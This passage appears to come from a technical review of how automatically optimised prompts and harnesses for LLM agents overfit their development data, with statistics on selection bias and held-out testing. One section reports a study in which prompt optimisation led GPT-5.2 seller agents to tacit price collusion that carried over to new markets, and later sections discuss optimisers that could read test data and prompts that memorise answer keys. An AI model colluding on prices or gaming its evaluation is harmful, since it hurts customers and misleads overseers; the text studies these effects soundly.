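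The gain of 1.6 chips on new hands is good evidence that some of what GPT-4 wrote was useful beyond the hands it came from. Zhang and colleagues gave no scores for the training hands, so nobody can calculate the generalisation gap, or how much of the benefit was lost on new hands. Because the training hands were chosen for being hard, the experimenter would also need the unlearned prompt's scores on both sets.

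They also did not test the system without replay verification or without the search. Their ablations removed only the beliefs or the learning as a whole. Replay may have filtered out a lot of bad advice, or all the benefit may have come from the later comparison on development hands.

The agent faced the same opponents in training and testing (DQN, DMC and GPT-3.5), so any notes it had made on how they played still applied. When learning raised the agent's winnings by 1.6 chips, DQN's losses grew by 0.9, more than the changes for DMC and GPT-3.5 together. The agent may have learned how to exploit DQN, or it may have learned to play better poker in general, which takes the most chips from the weakest player. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the agent against opponents it has not met, not just with new cards.

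Advice about rare hands also has little effect on an average over new hands. In 100 deals of four hands each, only about four hands would be a seven and a two of different suits. The agent would play each of these from four seats, which makes about 15 games in all. If it lost 2 chips every time it followed the advice "Call with 7-2", its average over 1,600 games would fall by 0.02 chips, far too little to notice.

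### Unseen seeds in two longer games

In *DemoEvolve*, Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with games much longer than a hand of poker, which is over in minutes. In Balatro, the player builds a deck of cards and scores points with poker hands, and in Slay the Spire 2, the player builds a deck to fight through the floors of a tower. A game takes hundreds of decisions, and an early purchase may decide whether the player survives much later.

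The system changes the whole harness, not only the prompt. GPT-5.4 plays, and Claude Opus 4.7 reads the records of past games and edits the harness. Each game had five fixed seeds, three for development and two held out. Claude Opus 4.7 edited the harness for ten rounds and had no access to games, scores or records from the held-out seeds. Each candidate harness played one game on every development seed. The selected harness then started afresh and played three games on each of the five seeds.

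The study compared three sources of evidence for the edits. In the first condition, the editing model had only the agent's own games. In the second, it could also search the web. In the third, DemoEvolve, it had nine successful games by human players, all recorded on the development seeds. The table gives the average round reached in Balatro and the average floor reached in Slay the Spire 2.

| Harness | Balatro, development | Balatro, held out | Spire 2, development | Spire 2, held out |
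|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Edited from own games | 19.3 | 16.3 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Edited from own games and web search | 16.7 | 17.0 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| Edited from own games and human games (DemoEvolve) | 23.3 | 20.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |

The original harness played the same seeds, so the table shows how much of each gain carried over to the held-out seeds. In Slay the Spire 2, DemoEvolve gained 10.3 floors on the development seeds and 10.7 on the held-out seeds. In Balatro, it gained 6.3 rounds on the development seeds but only 3.2 on the held-out seeds, about half as much.

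The harness edited from the agent's own games gained 2.3 rounds on Balatro's development seeds and lost half a round on the held-out seeds. The gain was luck rather than overfitting, because the playing model never received the edit's advice. The edit was meant to warn the model about an opponent that disables all face cards, but a programming error kept the warning from ever appearing. Che and colleagues searched 517 requests to the model and found no trace of it.

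Che and colleagues also summarised the human games and put the summaries straight into the original prompt. In Balatro, summaries for each stage of the game raised the development score from 17.0 to 20.6 but left the held-out score at 16.8. The humans had played on the development seeds, so the advice may have suited those seeds, even though the summarising model was told to leave out anything specific to a seed. But the same method lowered both scores in Slay the Spire 2, to 14.9 and 14.7, and with so few games, chance could explain much of the pattern.

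In *DemoEvolve*, Che and colleagues compared their method with the original harness by shuffling the two sets of results within each seed and counting how often the shuffled results differed by at least as much as the real ones. The p-value was 0.023 for Balatro and well below 0.001 for Slay the Spire 2. Because the test treats the five seeds as fixed, it shows that the improvement on these seeds is more than variation between runs, but not that other seeds would give the same improvement. It also pools the held-out seeds with the three development seeds that the program had used to select the harness.

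The most direct evidence on new seeds is that DemoEvolve did better on all four held-out seeds, two in each game. If the new harness made no difference and each seed were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 16. Each condition also had only one complete run of the editing process, and a second run might have produced a better or worse harness.

Che and colleagues used more seeds in a shorter game, Liar's Dice, in which two players bid on the values of dice that they partly hide from each other. They tested on 30 new seeds and played each twice with the seats swapped, a two-player version of Agent-Pro's rotation. The agent's own games were enough to improve its play on these seeds. With 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.80, and it improved in all six combinations of models and rules. The edited harnesses calculated the probability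 that a bid was true and checked which bids were legal, which is just as useful on new rolls of the dice.

### Repeated runs and distinct scenarios

Che and colleagues scored each harness on six held-out games in Balatro, but these came from only two seeds. Six seeds with one game each would have cost about the same. The formula for the variance of an average score, B/n + W/(nk) for n scenarios played k times each, shows which is better. If the experimenter can afford N games in total, then n = N/k and the variance becomes

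(Bk + W) / N.

For a given number of games, playing one game in each of many scenarios always gives a better estimate of performance on the whole distribution than playing several in each of a few.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a realistic example in which each result is a win or a loss and the chance of winning varies evenly across scenarios from 0 to 1. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. Playing every scenario twice reduces the variance by a third, and playing each four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, a reduction that three times as many scenarios with one game each would also achieve. The table uses these values for a test of 120 games.

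| Scenarios | Games in each | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20.7 points |
| 5 | 24 | 13.4 points |
| 20 | 6 | 7.5 points |
| 60 | 2 | 5.3 points |
| 120 | 1 | 4.6 points |

The BabyAI test by Fernandes and colleagues is structured like the middle row. Treating its 120 games as independent would give the standard error in the last row, which is too small.

Miller found this mistake to be costly in ordinary language-model tests. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions, but they concern only 588 passages. The standard error that allowed for this grouping was three times the one that ignored it. The usual correction appears in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. If each group contains m results and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance is larger than for independent results by a factor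 of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

With Agent-Pro's 16 versions of each deal and a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 8.5, and the 1,600 games would be equivalent to 188 independent ones. The true correlation depends on what the experimenter is measuring. For the agent's own winnings it may even be negative, because an agent that holds the aces in one version has to hold the weaker hands in others, which is why the rotation helps. For the difference between two prompts it is more likely to be positive, because if a board makes calling with a weak hand profitable, it will do so in several versions. The safe method is to average the 16 games of each deal and treat the result as one observation, which gives Agent-Pro 100 observations.

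Zhang and colleagues' closer study of how the agent's style changed calls for the same care, because its 20 hands are ten deals that each appear twice, with the cards moved between players.

A test needs more scenarios to detect a smaller effect. Suppose that two prompts play the same scenarios once each and that their results differ in a quarter of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in win rate at the 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 40 scenarios for a difference of 20 percentage points, 190 for 10 points and 780 for 5 points.

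Having very few scenarios causes a further problem, because the experimenter has to estimate the variation between them from the same data. With two scenarios, a 95% confidence interval extends almost 13 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two for 50 scenarios. *GYROval* repeats a rule of thumb from econometrics that standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

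A test of only a few games can detect a large improvement but may miss a small one. In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for the board game Settlers of Catan on a small map, then tested the best one in ten games on the full map against the same computer opponent. Claude 3.7's average score rose from 3.7 points with a basic prompt to 7.2 with the optimised one, and GPT-4o's rose from 3.6 to 4.4, where ten points wins the game. If scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages of ten games has a standard error of about 1.1. Claude 3.7's improvement is then probably real, while GPT-4o's could be chance.

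There are two good reasons to repeat games during optimisation. Che and colleagues kept their development seeds fixed so that a change in score would reflect the edit rather than a different seed, and they called this an engineering trade-off, since each long game costs money. Repeated games are also the only way to measure how much a policy's results vary in the same scenario. Neither reason applies to the final test, where playing one game on each of many seeds is the better use of the budget. Che and colleagues paid about $2.13 in model fees per game of Balatro, so testing a harness once on each of 50 new seeds would have cost about $107, less than the $128 they spent on games during a typical search.

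### A harmful strategy that carried over to new markets

A strategy can pass a test on new scenarios and still be undesirable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) gives an example from a simulated market. Two GPT-5.2 agents each sold one product and set its price over 30 periods. They saw each other's prices but could not communicate. After each round of markets, a model read the records and rewrote the sellers' shared prompt to try to raise their total profit.

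Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without any agreement, by responding to each other's public prices. To measure this, Tian calculated two reference prices for each market. At the competitive price, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge. Neither agent had access to these reference prices.

The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any optimisation. Three rounds of prompt rewriting did not significantly change their total profit, but prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). The optimised prompts contained advice to keep a stable discount to the competitor's price, avoid identical prices, and "ratchet" their price upward when the competitor's price drifted up.

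To guard against overfitting, Tian told the model rewriting the prompt to give only general advice and to leave out specific prices and profits, because the market might change. Tian optimised the prompt in four markets and then tested it in four others with different patterns of demand. The agents kept their prices high and stable there too. This suggests that the prompt's advice applies beyond the markets used to develop it, but four markets is a small test. Both sellers also used the same prompt, so the test doesn't show how the strategy would fare against a competitor using a different one.

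This result is a success for the sellers but harms their customers. The score R counted only the sellers' profit. A held-out test estimates the true value V more accurately, but it uses the same R, so it can't detect a harm that R leaves out. Better generalisation makes the harm worse, because if the prompt had fitted only the four training markets, the collusion might have broken down as soon as demand changed.

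An experimenter who cares about such harms has to measure them separately on the held-out scenarios. Tian could measure them because the simulated market had known demand, which made it possible to calculate what competitive sellers would have charged.

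## How searching over many candidate policies inflates their scores

Because development scores are used to choose between policies, the winner's score tends to be too high, even if nothing in its prompt refers to a particular deal. The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as each candidate plays more games. Agent-Pro compared many candidates on very few hands.

### Agent-Pro's depth-first search

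After a new text had passed its replay, Zhang and colleagues checked the resulting prompt on two hands drawn from the 20 in the development set. With 16 versions of each hand, a score came from 32 games, and it measured the agent's margin over its best opponent. These scores guided a depth-first search, which follows one branch of a tree as far as it can before trying another:

1. The model writes up to eight candidates from the current policy.
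2. The program scores the first candidate. If it beats the current policy, the program accepts it and continues from there without scoring the other seven.
3. If it does not, the program rejects it and scores the next one.
4. If all eight fail, the program backtracks to a sibling of the current policy, plays on with that one, and has the model write eight new candidates from it.
5. The search ends when it finds no further improvement or the training hands run out. It returns the policy with the highest score in the whole tree.

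Suppose the current policy has a margin of −3 chips and its first three candidates score −5, −4 and −1. The third becomes the current policy because its score is above −3. If its own eight candidates all score below −1, the program goes back to the earlier candidates and resumes with the fourth.

In addition to the replay, the search includes a test on different hands and can backtrack from a dead end. A simpler system would keep every text that passed its replay, so any bad advice that passed would stay in the prompt permanently.

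Fernandes and colleagues ran one version of their BabyAI experiment without such a test, so the program accepted every edit the model proposed. The model still wrote some very good prompts, but later edits made them worse, especially on the hardest task. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer distinguish good edits from bad ones because its history listed all of them as accepted.

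Some evidence also supports keeping a tree. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for better harnesses on six benchmarks of coding, web interaction and other agent tasks. With 15 attempts per benchmark, its tree search averaged 69.5% on held-out tasks, against 65.5% for Meta-Harness, which refines its harness without a persistent tree. HarnessFlow also supplied a library of ready-made components, so the tree may account for only part of the difference.

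### The best of eight equal candidates

Write the measured score of candidate i as

M_i = V_i + e_i,

where V_i is its true value and e_i is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each score is unbiased by itself. But the candidate with the highest score probably got there partly through good luck, so for the winner the noise no longer averages zero:

E[M_winner] = E[V_winner] + E[e_winner], with E[e_winner] > 0.

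If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's lead is all noise. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate, measured in standard deviations of the noise, depends only on the number of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 σ |
| 8 | 1.42 σ |
| 20 | 1.87 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ |

Suppose again that scores averaged over the 16 versions of a deal have a standard deviation of 5 chips across deals. For two deals, σ is 3.5 chips, so the best of eight equally good candidates would look 5 chips better than it is. By comparison, GPT-4's whole gain from learning was 1.6 chips on the 100 test hands.

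Choosing the candidate with the top score can still be right. If the candidates' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 chip, the winner of eight will on average score 5.2 chips above the group's mean but be only 0.4 chips better, so its score overstates the improvement by 4.8 chips. The overestimate becomes small when one candidate is far better than the rest, because it would win even without a lucky score.

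These figures apply only if luck affects each candidate's score independently. If all eight candidates play the same two hands, an easy deal raises all their scores and does not affect which one wins. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether a candidate and its parent played the same hands. If the hands were different, a candidate could replace its parent just because it was dealt an easier pair.

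Agent-Pro's search was still biased even though it stopped at the first improvement instead of scoring all eight candidates. Suppose equally good candidates are scored one after another, and each replaces the best so far if it scores higher. The k-th candidate sets a new record with probability 1/k, so a series of 100 will produce on average 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about four, records after the first candidate, and the log will show these as improvements even though no candidate is better than another. Because Agent-Pro returned the highest score in the whole tree, the relevant row of the table above is the one for the total number of policies it scored, which could be far more than eight.

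Zhang and colleagues also measured their agent's winnings after every ten rounds of learning. Winnings rose quickly at first with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, by up to 2.1 chips for GPT-4 and 2.3 for GPT-3.5. With Llama 2, they fell during the first half of learning and recovered only in the second. A search that accepts a prompt only when it beats its parent should not produce such a decline if its scores are accurate. Either the scores from two hands were misleading or the decline was noise.

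### How a lucky parent blocks a better child

An overestimated score can also make the program reject better candidates if it stores the score and requires later candidates to beat it. Suppose a parent was the best of eight equal candidates, so its recorded score is 1.42 σ too high. A child that is truly better by 1 σ will beat that record only 34% of the time. If the parent played again alongside the child, the child would score higher 76% of the time.

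Trying more candidates makes the program more likely to find a better one, but it also gives candidates that are no better more chances to score high by luck. Suppose the parent scored highest among eight equally good candidates, and the program then tries eight more that are exactly as good. The highest of the 16 scores is equally likely to be in either group, so there is an even chance that the program replaces the parent with a candidate that is no better. If it does, later candidates have to beat an even higher score.

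### A guarantee for candidates chosen in advance

For success rates, it is possible to calculate how many games make every score in a search reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, the success rate over n independent games differs from its true value by ε or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With N candidates, the probability that at least one of them is so far off is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk one is willing to take, gives

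ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N scores, including the highest, are within ε of their true values. The table gives ε in percentage points for 95% confidence.

| Candidates | 20 games each | 100 games each | 500 games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| 20 | 41 | 18 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 23 | 10 |

The number of candidates has little effect on the margin because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 widens the margin less than cutting the games from 500 to 100. The formula gives a worst-case margin, and typical errors are about half as large. If 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50% and each plays 20 games, the standard error of each score is 11 points, and the best prompt would score about 21 points too high.

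The guarantee holds even if all the candidates play the same games, but the list of candidates must be fixed before anyone sees a score. Agent-Pro's search breaks this condition at every step, because earlier scores determine which policy the next candidates come from.

### Reusing a development set adaptively

In a simple game, an agent must choose the left or right door on each of 100 development maps, where a coin toss has decided which door wins. The maps contain no clues to the answer, so every policy has a true win rate of 50%. If an optimiser tries 101 arbitrary, unrelated rules, such as going left when the key is yellow, the best of them will win about 62 of the 100 games.

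The optimiser now reverses every rule that won fewer than half of its games, then writes one last prompt that follows the majority of the 101 rules. Each rule agrees with the winning doors slightly more often than chance, and the majority adds up these small advantages. This prompt will win about 79% of the development games and half of any new ones. For 102 candidates and 100 games, the formula gives a margin of 20 points, but this score is 29 points too high. It exceeds the margin because the optimiser built the last prompt from the scores of the others, so the prompt could not have been on a list drawn up in advance.

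*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that an honest analyst can also overfit a holdout set by using it to choose variables. In one of the paper's simulations, the labels were random, yet a classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate on the reused holdout.

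Two proposed methods limit how much each score reveals about the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues place an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. It returns only the training score when the training and holdout scores roughly agree, and otherwise returns the holdout score with added noise. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions but shrinks only with roughly the cube root of the number of test examples, so with 20 games the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

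When a language model rewrites prompts by merging edits that happened to score well, it inflates the scores in a milder, unintentional version of cheating. The size of the effect depends on the system, and the published data for one of the game optimisers are enough to estimate it.

### RAPOA's two gates

In June 2026 Fernandes and colleagues introduced RAPOA (Reward-driven Automatic Prompt Optimisation for Agentic systems), the BabyAI optimiser from the first section. The agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, which uses one prompt to describe what matters in the current view and another to choose an action based on that description. The optimiser may edit either prompt.

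An edit has to pass one gate on the current cycle's fresh maps and another on 20 selection maps that stay fixed for the whole run. The final test is 120 games on 20 other maps. Fernandes and colleagues tried two versions of the first gate. The strict version uses all 20 of the cycle's maps, while the lenient version replays only the six whose records the model read before writing the edit.

Fernandes and colleagues tell the editing model which earlier edits passed or failed, but not by how much, so that the size of the scores will not mislead it. This limit on feedback resembles the restrictions that Blum and Hardt recommend.

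The table gives held-out success rates with an acceptance threshold of 0.05, starting from a detailed hand-written prompt.

| Task | Starting prompt | Optimised, strict first gate | Optimised, lenient first gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | no edit accepted | 100% |
| Pick up an object | 95.8% | 93.3% | no edit accepted |
| Open a door | 54.2% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Pick up one object, then go to another | 69.2% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
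| Put one object next to another | 8.3% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

Fernandes and colleagues report that the best variant raised the average over the five tasks from 65.5% to 79.2%. The last column gives an average of 80.8% if the prompt without an accepted edit keeps its old score. With a minimal starting prompt, the average rose only from 59.8% to 62.2%. For an older agent with a single prompt, it rose from 29.3% to 49.0%. Choosing the best variant after seeing the test scores inflates the reported result, but probably only slightly, because each average is based on 600 games.

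Most of the improvement came from one task, and only with the lenient gate. When the experiment was repeated with four thresholds, all four lenient runs on this task finished at least 14 points above all four strict ones. If the gates were equally good, this ordering would happen one time in 70. But the evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because the task was singled out from several after its results stood out. The paper's explanation is that an agent succeeding on only one or two maps out of 20 gives the optimiser very little information, and a strict gate then rejects edits that would have led to later improvements.

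### A five-point threshold and the noise of 20 games

With 20 games, a threshold of 0.05 is a margin of one win. If an original prompt and an edited one both win half of the time, the difference between their scores over 20 independent games each has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The edited prompt will beat the original by at least one win 44% of the time, and by at least two wins 32% of the time. If an edit has to gain at least two wins at each of two gates, and both prompts play new games at each gate, an edit with no effect passes both about one time in ten. Over 20 cycles, at least one such edit would pass in nearly nine runs out of ten.

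The threshold would have to be about 26 points to limit the chance of a false pass at a single gate to 5%. Keeping the threshold at five points would require about 540 games per prompt to achieve the same limit.

It is not entirely clear how RAPOA applied its threshold. In the published algorithm, an edit must meet the threshold at both gates, but in one run the program accepted an edit that lowered the success rate on the selection maps from 95% to 90%. The program may have applied the threshold only at the first gate. Or it may have compared rewards instead of success rates. Rewards could rise while the success rate fell, because BabyAI gives a higher reward when the agent finishes sooner.

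In four runs on the door-opening task, the same minimal starting prompt scored 30%, 40%, 40% and 45% on the selection maps, which should have been identical because all runs shared a base seed. Because of this noise, an edit could beat the starting prompt's score much more easily in the 30% run than in the 45% run.

Fernandes and colleagues ran 80 combinations of task, starting prompt, gate and threshold. In the 31 where the program accepted exactly one edit, that edit raised the success rate by an average of about 10 points on the selection maps but less than 2 points on the test maps. Both figures are differences from the same starting prompt, so easier maps cannot explain the gap, and selection bias is the most likely cause.

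One run on the hardest task also looks like a case of a lucky parent. The starting prompt scored 5% on the selection maps, and the first edit scored 30%. On the test maps, the edited prompt succeeded 8.3% of the time, exactly as often as the starting prompt. The program accepted nothing in the remaining 19 cycles, although other runs from the same starting prompt reached 63% to 78%. This run had the strict gate and the highest threshold, 0.10, so a later edit may have needed more than 40% to replace a prompt that was really worth about 8%. (The published algorithm does not show whether the program stored the old score or measured it again.)

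Selection bias does not explain every gap between selection and test scores in RAPOA's results. On the task of picking up one object and then going to another, all 12 final prompts that contained an accepted edit did worse on the test maps than on the selection maps, by 16 points on average. But the detailed starting prompt, which the search had not selected, also did worse on the test maps. It scored 69% there and between 75% and 85% on the selection maps in runs that recorded it. So the selection maps were easier, and most of the gap on this task would have appeared without any search.

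The search produced real improvements on the hardest task. Of the eight runs from the detailed prompt, the six that accepted at least two edits scored between 42% and 78% on the test maps, while the two that accepted only one stayed at 8% and 11%. Twenty noisy games are enough to detect an improvement of 60 points, but not one of five or ten.

A higher threshold filters out more lucky edits, but it also rejects small real improvements. At 0.10, neither gate accepted any edit for six of the ten combinations of task and starting prompt. In some of these six, the agent already succeeded on nearly every map, so it had little room to improve.

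### Fresh games for the finalists

The remedy that takes the least compute is to use the noisy scores only to draw up a shortlist, then play the shortlisted prompts on fresh games. Luck from the search does not carry over to these games, so the score of a prompt that won by chance falls back to its true level. The shortlist should include the starting prompt, in case none of the others is actually better.

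For RAPOA, testing only the finalists on fresh maps would take fewer tokens than making every candidate's score accurate. On the hardest task, one game uses about 160,000 tokens and a whole run uses about 200 million, with less than 2% going to the model calls that analyse games and edit prompts. Playing five finalists on 100 fresh maps each would add about 80 million tokens, or 40%. Scoring one candidate per cycle on 500 selection maps would use about 1.6 billion tokens, eight times as many as the original run.

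Picking the best of five finalists inflates the winner's score, even when they are tested on fresh games. If all five are equally good and succeed half of the time, the highest score after each plays 100 games will be about 6 percentage points too high on average. An experimenter who wants to report the winner's score needs to test it on another set of games that weren't used to choose it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, left these decisions to the model. Their optimiser often tested a promising prompt on more training examples before running it on the validation set. At the end, the model reviewed the whole history and chose or wrote the final prompt, instead of the prompt with the highest validation score being selected automatically. On command-line tasks, the agent's held-out score rose to 53.3%, compared with 42.2% for GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser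 given the same number of calls to the playing model. The two systems differ in many ways, so the final choice may have contributed little to the gap. But Li and colleagues observed cases in which the model's choice did better on the test set than the prompt with the highest validation score.

### Larger and changing development sets

Small development sets make it hard to rank candidates. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) optimised harnesses for three text-classification tasks, with 130 validation examples in total. They scored each of 60 candidates on a small sample, then scored all 60 on the full set to check the ranking. With eight examples per candidate, the rank correlation between sample and full-set scores was 0.13, hardly better than random order. With 26 examples it was 0.62, but the candidate ranked first on the sample was 12th on the full set. When all candidates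 were scored on the same eight examples, 13 to 16 of them tied for the highest score, so the choice among them was arbitrary.

These examples were single classifications, not hands of poker, and a deal in 16 versions contains more information than one example. Still, the fraction of the development set that produced these rankings is similar to Agent-Pro's two hands out of 20.

Drawing a new sample for every round prevents the optimiser from fitting one small set. In Miyai and colleagues' experiment, held-out accuracy was 47.2% with a fixed sample of 26 examples, 48.2% with fresh random samples of 26, and 48.6% with all 130 examples every time. With only three runs of each, a difference of one point is suggestive at best. Fresh samples also give better scores to candidates that draw easy examples, which Miyai and colleagues corrected for by weighting the results. They also favoured examples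 on which earlier candidates had disagreed, because examples that every candidate gets right, or that none does, cannot help to rank them. Together, these changes raised the accuracy to 49.3%.

One harness search used the same 89 long command-line tasks for the search and the final score, as earlier work had done, because a split would have left too few tasks for either purpose. The full search cost $117 in model fees with GPT-5.6 Luna and raised the success rate to 62.9%, from 52.8% for the better of two starting harnesses. Because the 62.9% was measured on the tasks used for the search, an unknown part of the improvement is selection bias.

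Hong and colleagues tested each candidate more heavily, running it five times on about 100 validation tasks. They also made their search less sensitive to the remaining noise. The program picks its next starting point at random from the top five harnesses instead of always continuing from the leader, so a harness that scored well by luck can't hold back the others for long. The program favours higher scores, and the scores' standard error determines how strongly. Based on scores alone, a harness that leads another by one standard error is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

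At the end, the program returns the harness with the highest validation score. That score averaged 74.2% over the six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% on the test tasks. Harder test tasks may explain some of the gap.

### Keeping test data out of the optimiser's reach

None of these measures protects the test set if the optimiser can see it, as a coding agent that can read files and run programs may be able to. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built around this problem. In it, a language model edits the prompts, tools and control code of another agent, which answers questions about documents, does research in a fixed collection, works at a command line or acts as a general assistant.

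Each agent's tasks are divided into three sets, and the optimiser gets less information about each successive set. It sees every question, result and full record for the development tasks, but only the average score for the validation tasks. The test tasks are not on the optimiser's computer, so it can't access them even if it ignores its instructions. A separate server runs them after the optimiser submits its final harness. For each of the first two sets, the server also limits the optimiser to 100 evaluations and to a total number of task runs equal to four times the number of tasks in the set.

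Li and colleagues also return only the average for their validation set, and they report that this avoided overfitting. But an average still contains information about the set, so an optimiser that receives many averages can adapt to it, as in the game with two doors.

Ursekar and colleagues had validation scores for 162 runs. In 115 of them, the final harness scored lower on the test set than the best validation score seen during the search. If either score were equally likely to be higher, this would happen in about 81 runs. Ursekar and colleagues point out that harder test tasks could produce the same pattern. The runs are also not independent. They share only four pairs of validation and test sets, so one hard test set would affect dozens of runs. The starting harness's scores on both sets would help to separate the effect of harder test tasks from inflation caused by the search, as they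 do for RAPOA.

Selection does the most harm when there is little left to gain. Ursekar and colleagues started some runs on the general-assistant tasks from a harness that did nothing, and others from one that already solved 59.6% of them. Runs from the empty harness removed an average of 31% of the remaining failures, compared with 2% for runs from the good one. Of the 15 combinations of optimising model and coding program they tested, five submitted harnesses that were worse on average than the good one they had started from.

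Even a well-protected test set measures performance only for the model that runs the harness. Ursekar and colleagues ran the final harnesses unchanged with two other models on the same test tasks. On three of the four kinds of task, the harnesses kept only part of their gain. In the best configuration for questions about documents, the harnesses removed 67% of the remaining failures with the model used in the search, but 46% and 17% with the other two.

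## Memorised details and narrow rules in optimised prompts

A reader can't tell from an optimised prompt whether it won the search by luck, but can check it for answers copied from the training scenarios, rules that fit only one case, or pages of added text. It is harder to tell whether such text does any harm. The most detailed experiment on this question used GEPA, the evolutionary optimiser that Li and colleagues took as their baseline.

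### How GEPA writes and selects prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed their optimiser for systems that contain one or more prompts. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The program divides its examples into a feedback set and a validation set, then repeats five steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. The program picks a parent from the prompts it has kept so far.
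2. The system attempts a small batch of feedback tasks with the parent prompt.
3. A language model reads the full records of these attempts, including the reasoning, the tool calls and any text from the scoring program, such as error messages. It then rewrites one prompt.
4. The system attempts the same batch again. If the score does not rise, the program discards the new prompt.
5. If the score does rise, the system attempts every validation task with the new prompt, and the program stores the score for each task.

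Step 4 is a replay verification on a few tasks, and step 5 adds a check on different tasks. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 1, the program can choose a parent that doesn't have the best average. For each validation task, it finds the highest score so far and the prompts that reached it. It removes any prompt that another one dominates, leaving what economists call a Pareto set. It then draws a parent at random from this set, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. Suppose prompt A solves 15 of 24 tasks and prompt B solves only 10, including two that A fails. B remains a possible parent, so a later rewrite can build on whatever solved those two.

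On four kinds of task with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always choosing the best prompt as the parent. But when scores are noisy, the rule can let a prompt that solved one hard task by luck stay in the pool for a long time.

One of GEPA's prompts is for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The optimiser expanded a one-line instruction into a page of advice on the second search. Most of the advice is general, such as looking for whatever the first search missed. But it includes the example query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which almost certainly comes from a training question. The example probably does no harm, because it illustrates a general rule.

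Copying is sometimes the aim. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to speed up a fixed list of graphics-card programs. They put the same programs in both sets and described this as letting the optimiser "overfit" them. As with Reflexion and the lamp, the result did not need to work anywhere else.

### A research agent tested on new topics

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026), Elias Lumer and three colleagues used GEPA to optimise the prompts of a research agent rather than a game-playing one. The agent answers factual questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. One prompt directs an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes the report, and another directs a researcher, which does the searching. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts.

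The reward for a report lies between 0 and 1:

reward = correct × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering).

The first factor is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, so a report without the right answer scores 0 overall. The terms in the brackets measure whether the cited pages exist, are relevant to the claim and support it, and whether the report numbers its citations properly. Language models judged relevance and support, and agreed with a human about 80% of the time on a sample of 45 citations.

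Lumer and colleagues treated all questions based on the same article as one topic and kept each topic within a single set. The training set had 24 questions on 12 topics, the validation set had 24 on 12 others, and the test set had 500 on a further 254. If they had divided the questions at random, an answer copied from one question could have helped with another about the same article.

GEPA produced six new prompts in 240 runs. The table shows the combined length of both prompts and the share of their words in sections that list training questions with their answers and sources.

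| Candidate | Rewritten from | Words | Answer key | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | – | 1,069 | 0% | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,754 | 24% | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1 | 2,535 | 40% | 0.795 |
| 3 | 2 | 3,068 | 40% | 0.867 |
| 4 (selected) | 2 | 3,611 | 48% | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4 | 4,039 | 59% | 0.805 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,336 | 50% | 0.840 |

The selected prompt raised the validation reward by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the test set it raised the reward by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. It did better than the starting prompt on 287 test questions, worse on 147 and equally well on 66. The prompt therefore improved results on new topics, but by only about two fifths as much as on the validation set.

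Two further runs of the optimiser gave validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147, and test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123 in the first run, 0.160 in the second and 0.034 in the third.

### Did the answer key earn anything?

In the table, validation reward and the share of memorised text rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. This does not establish that the answer key inflated the reward, because the same edits also added useful rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim.

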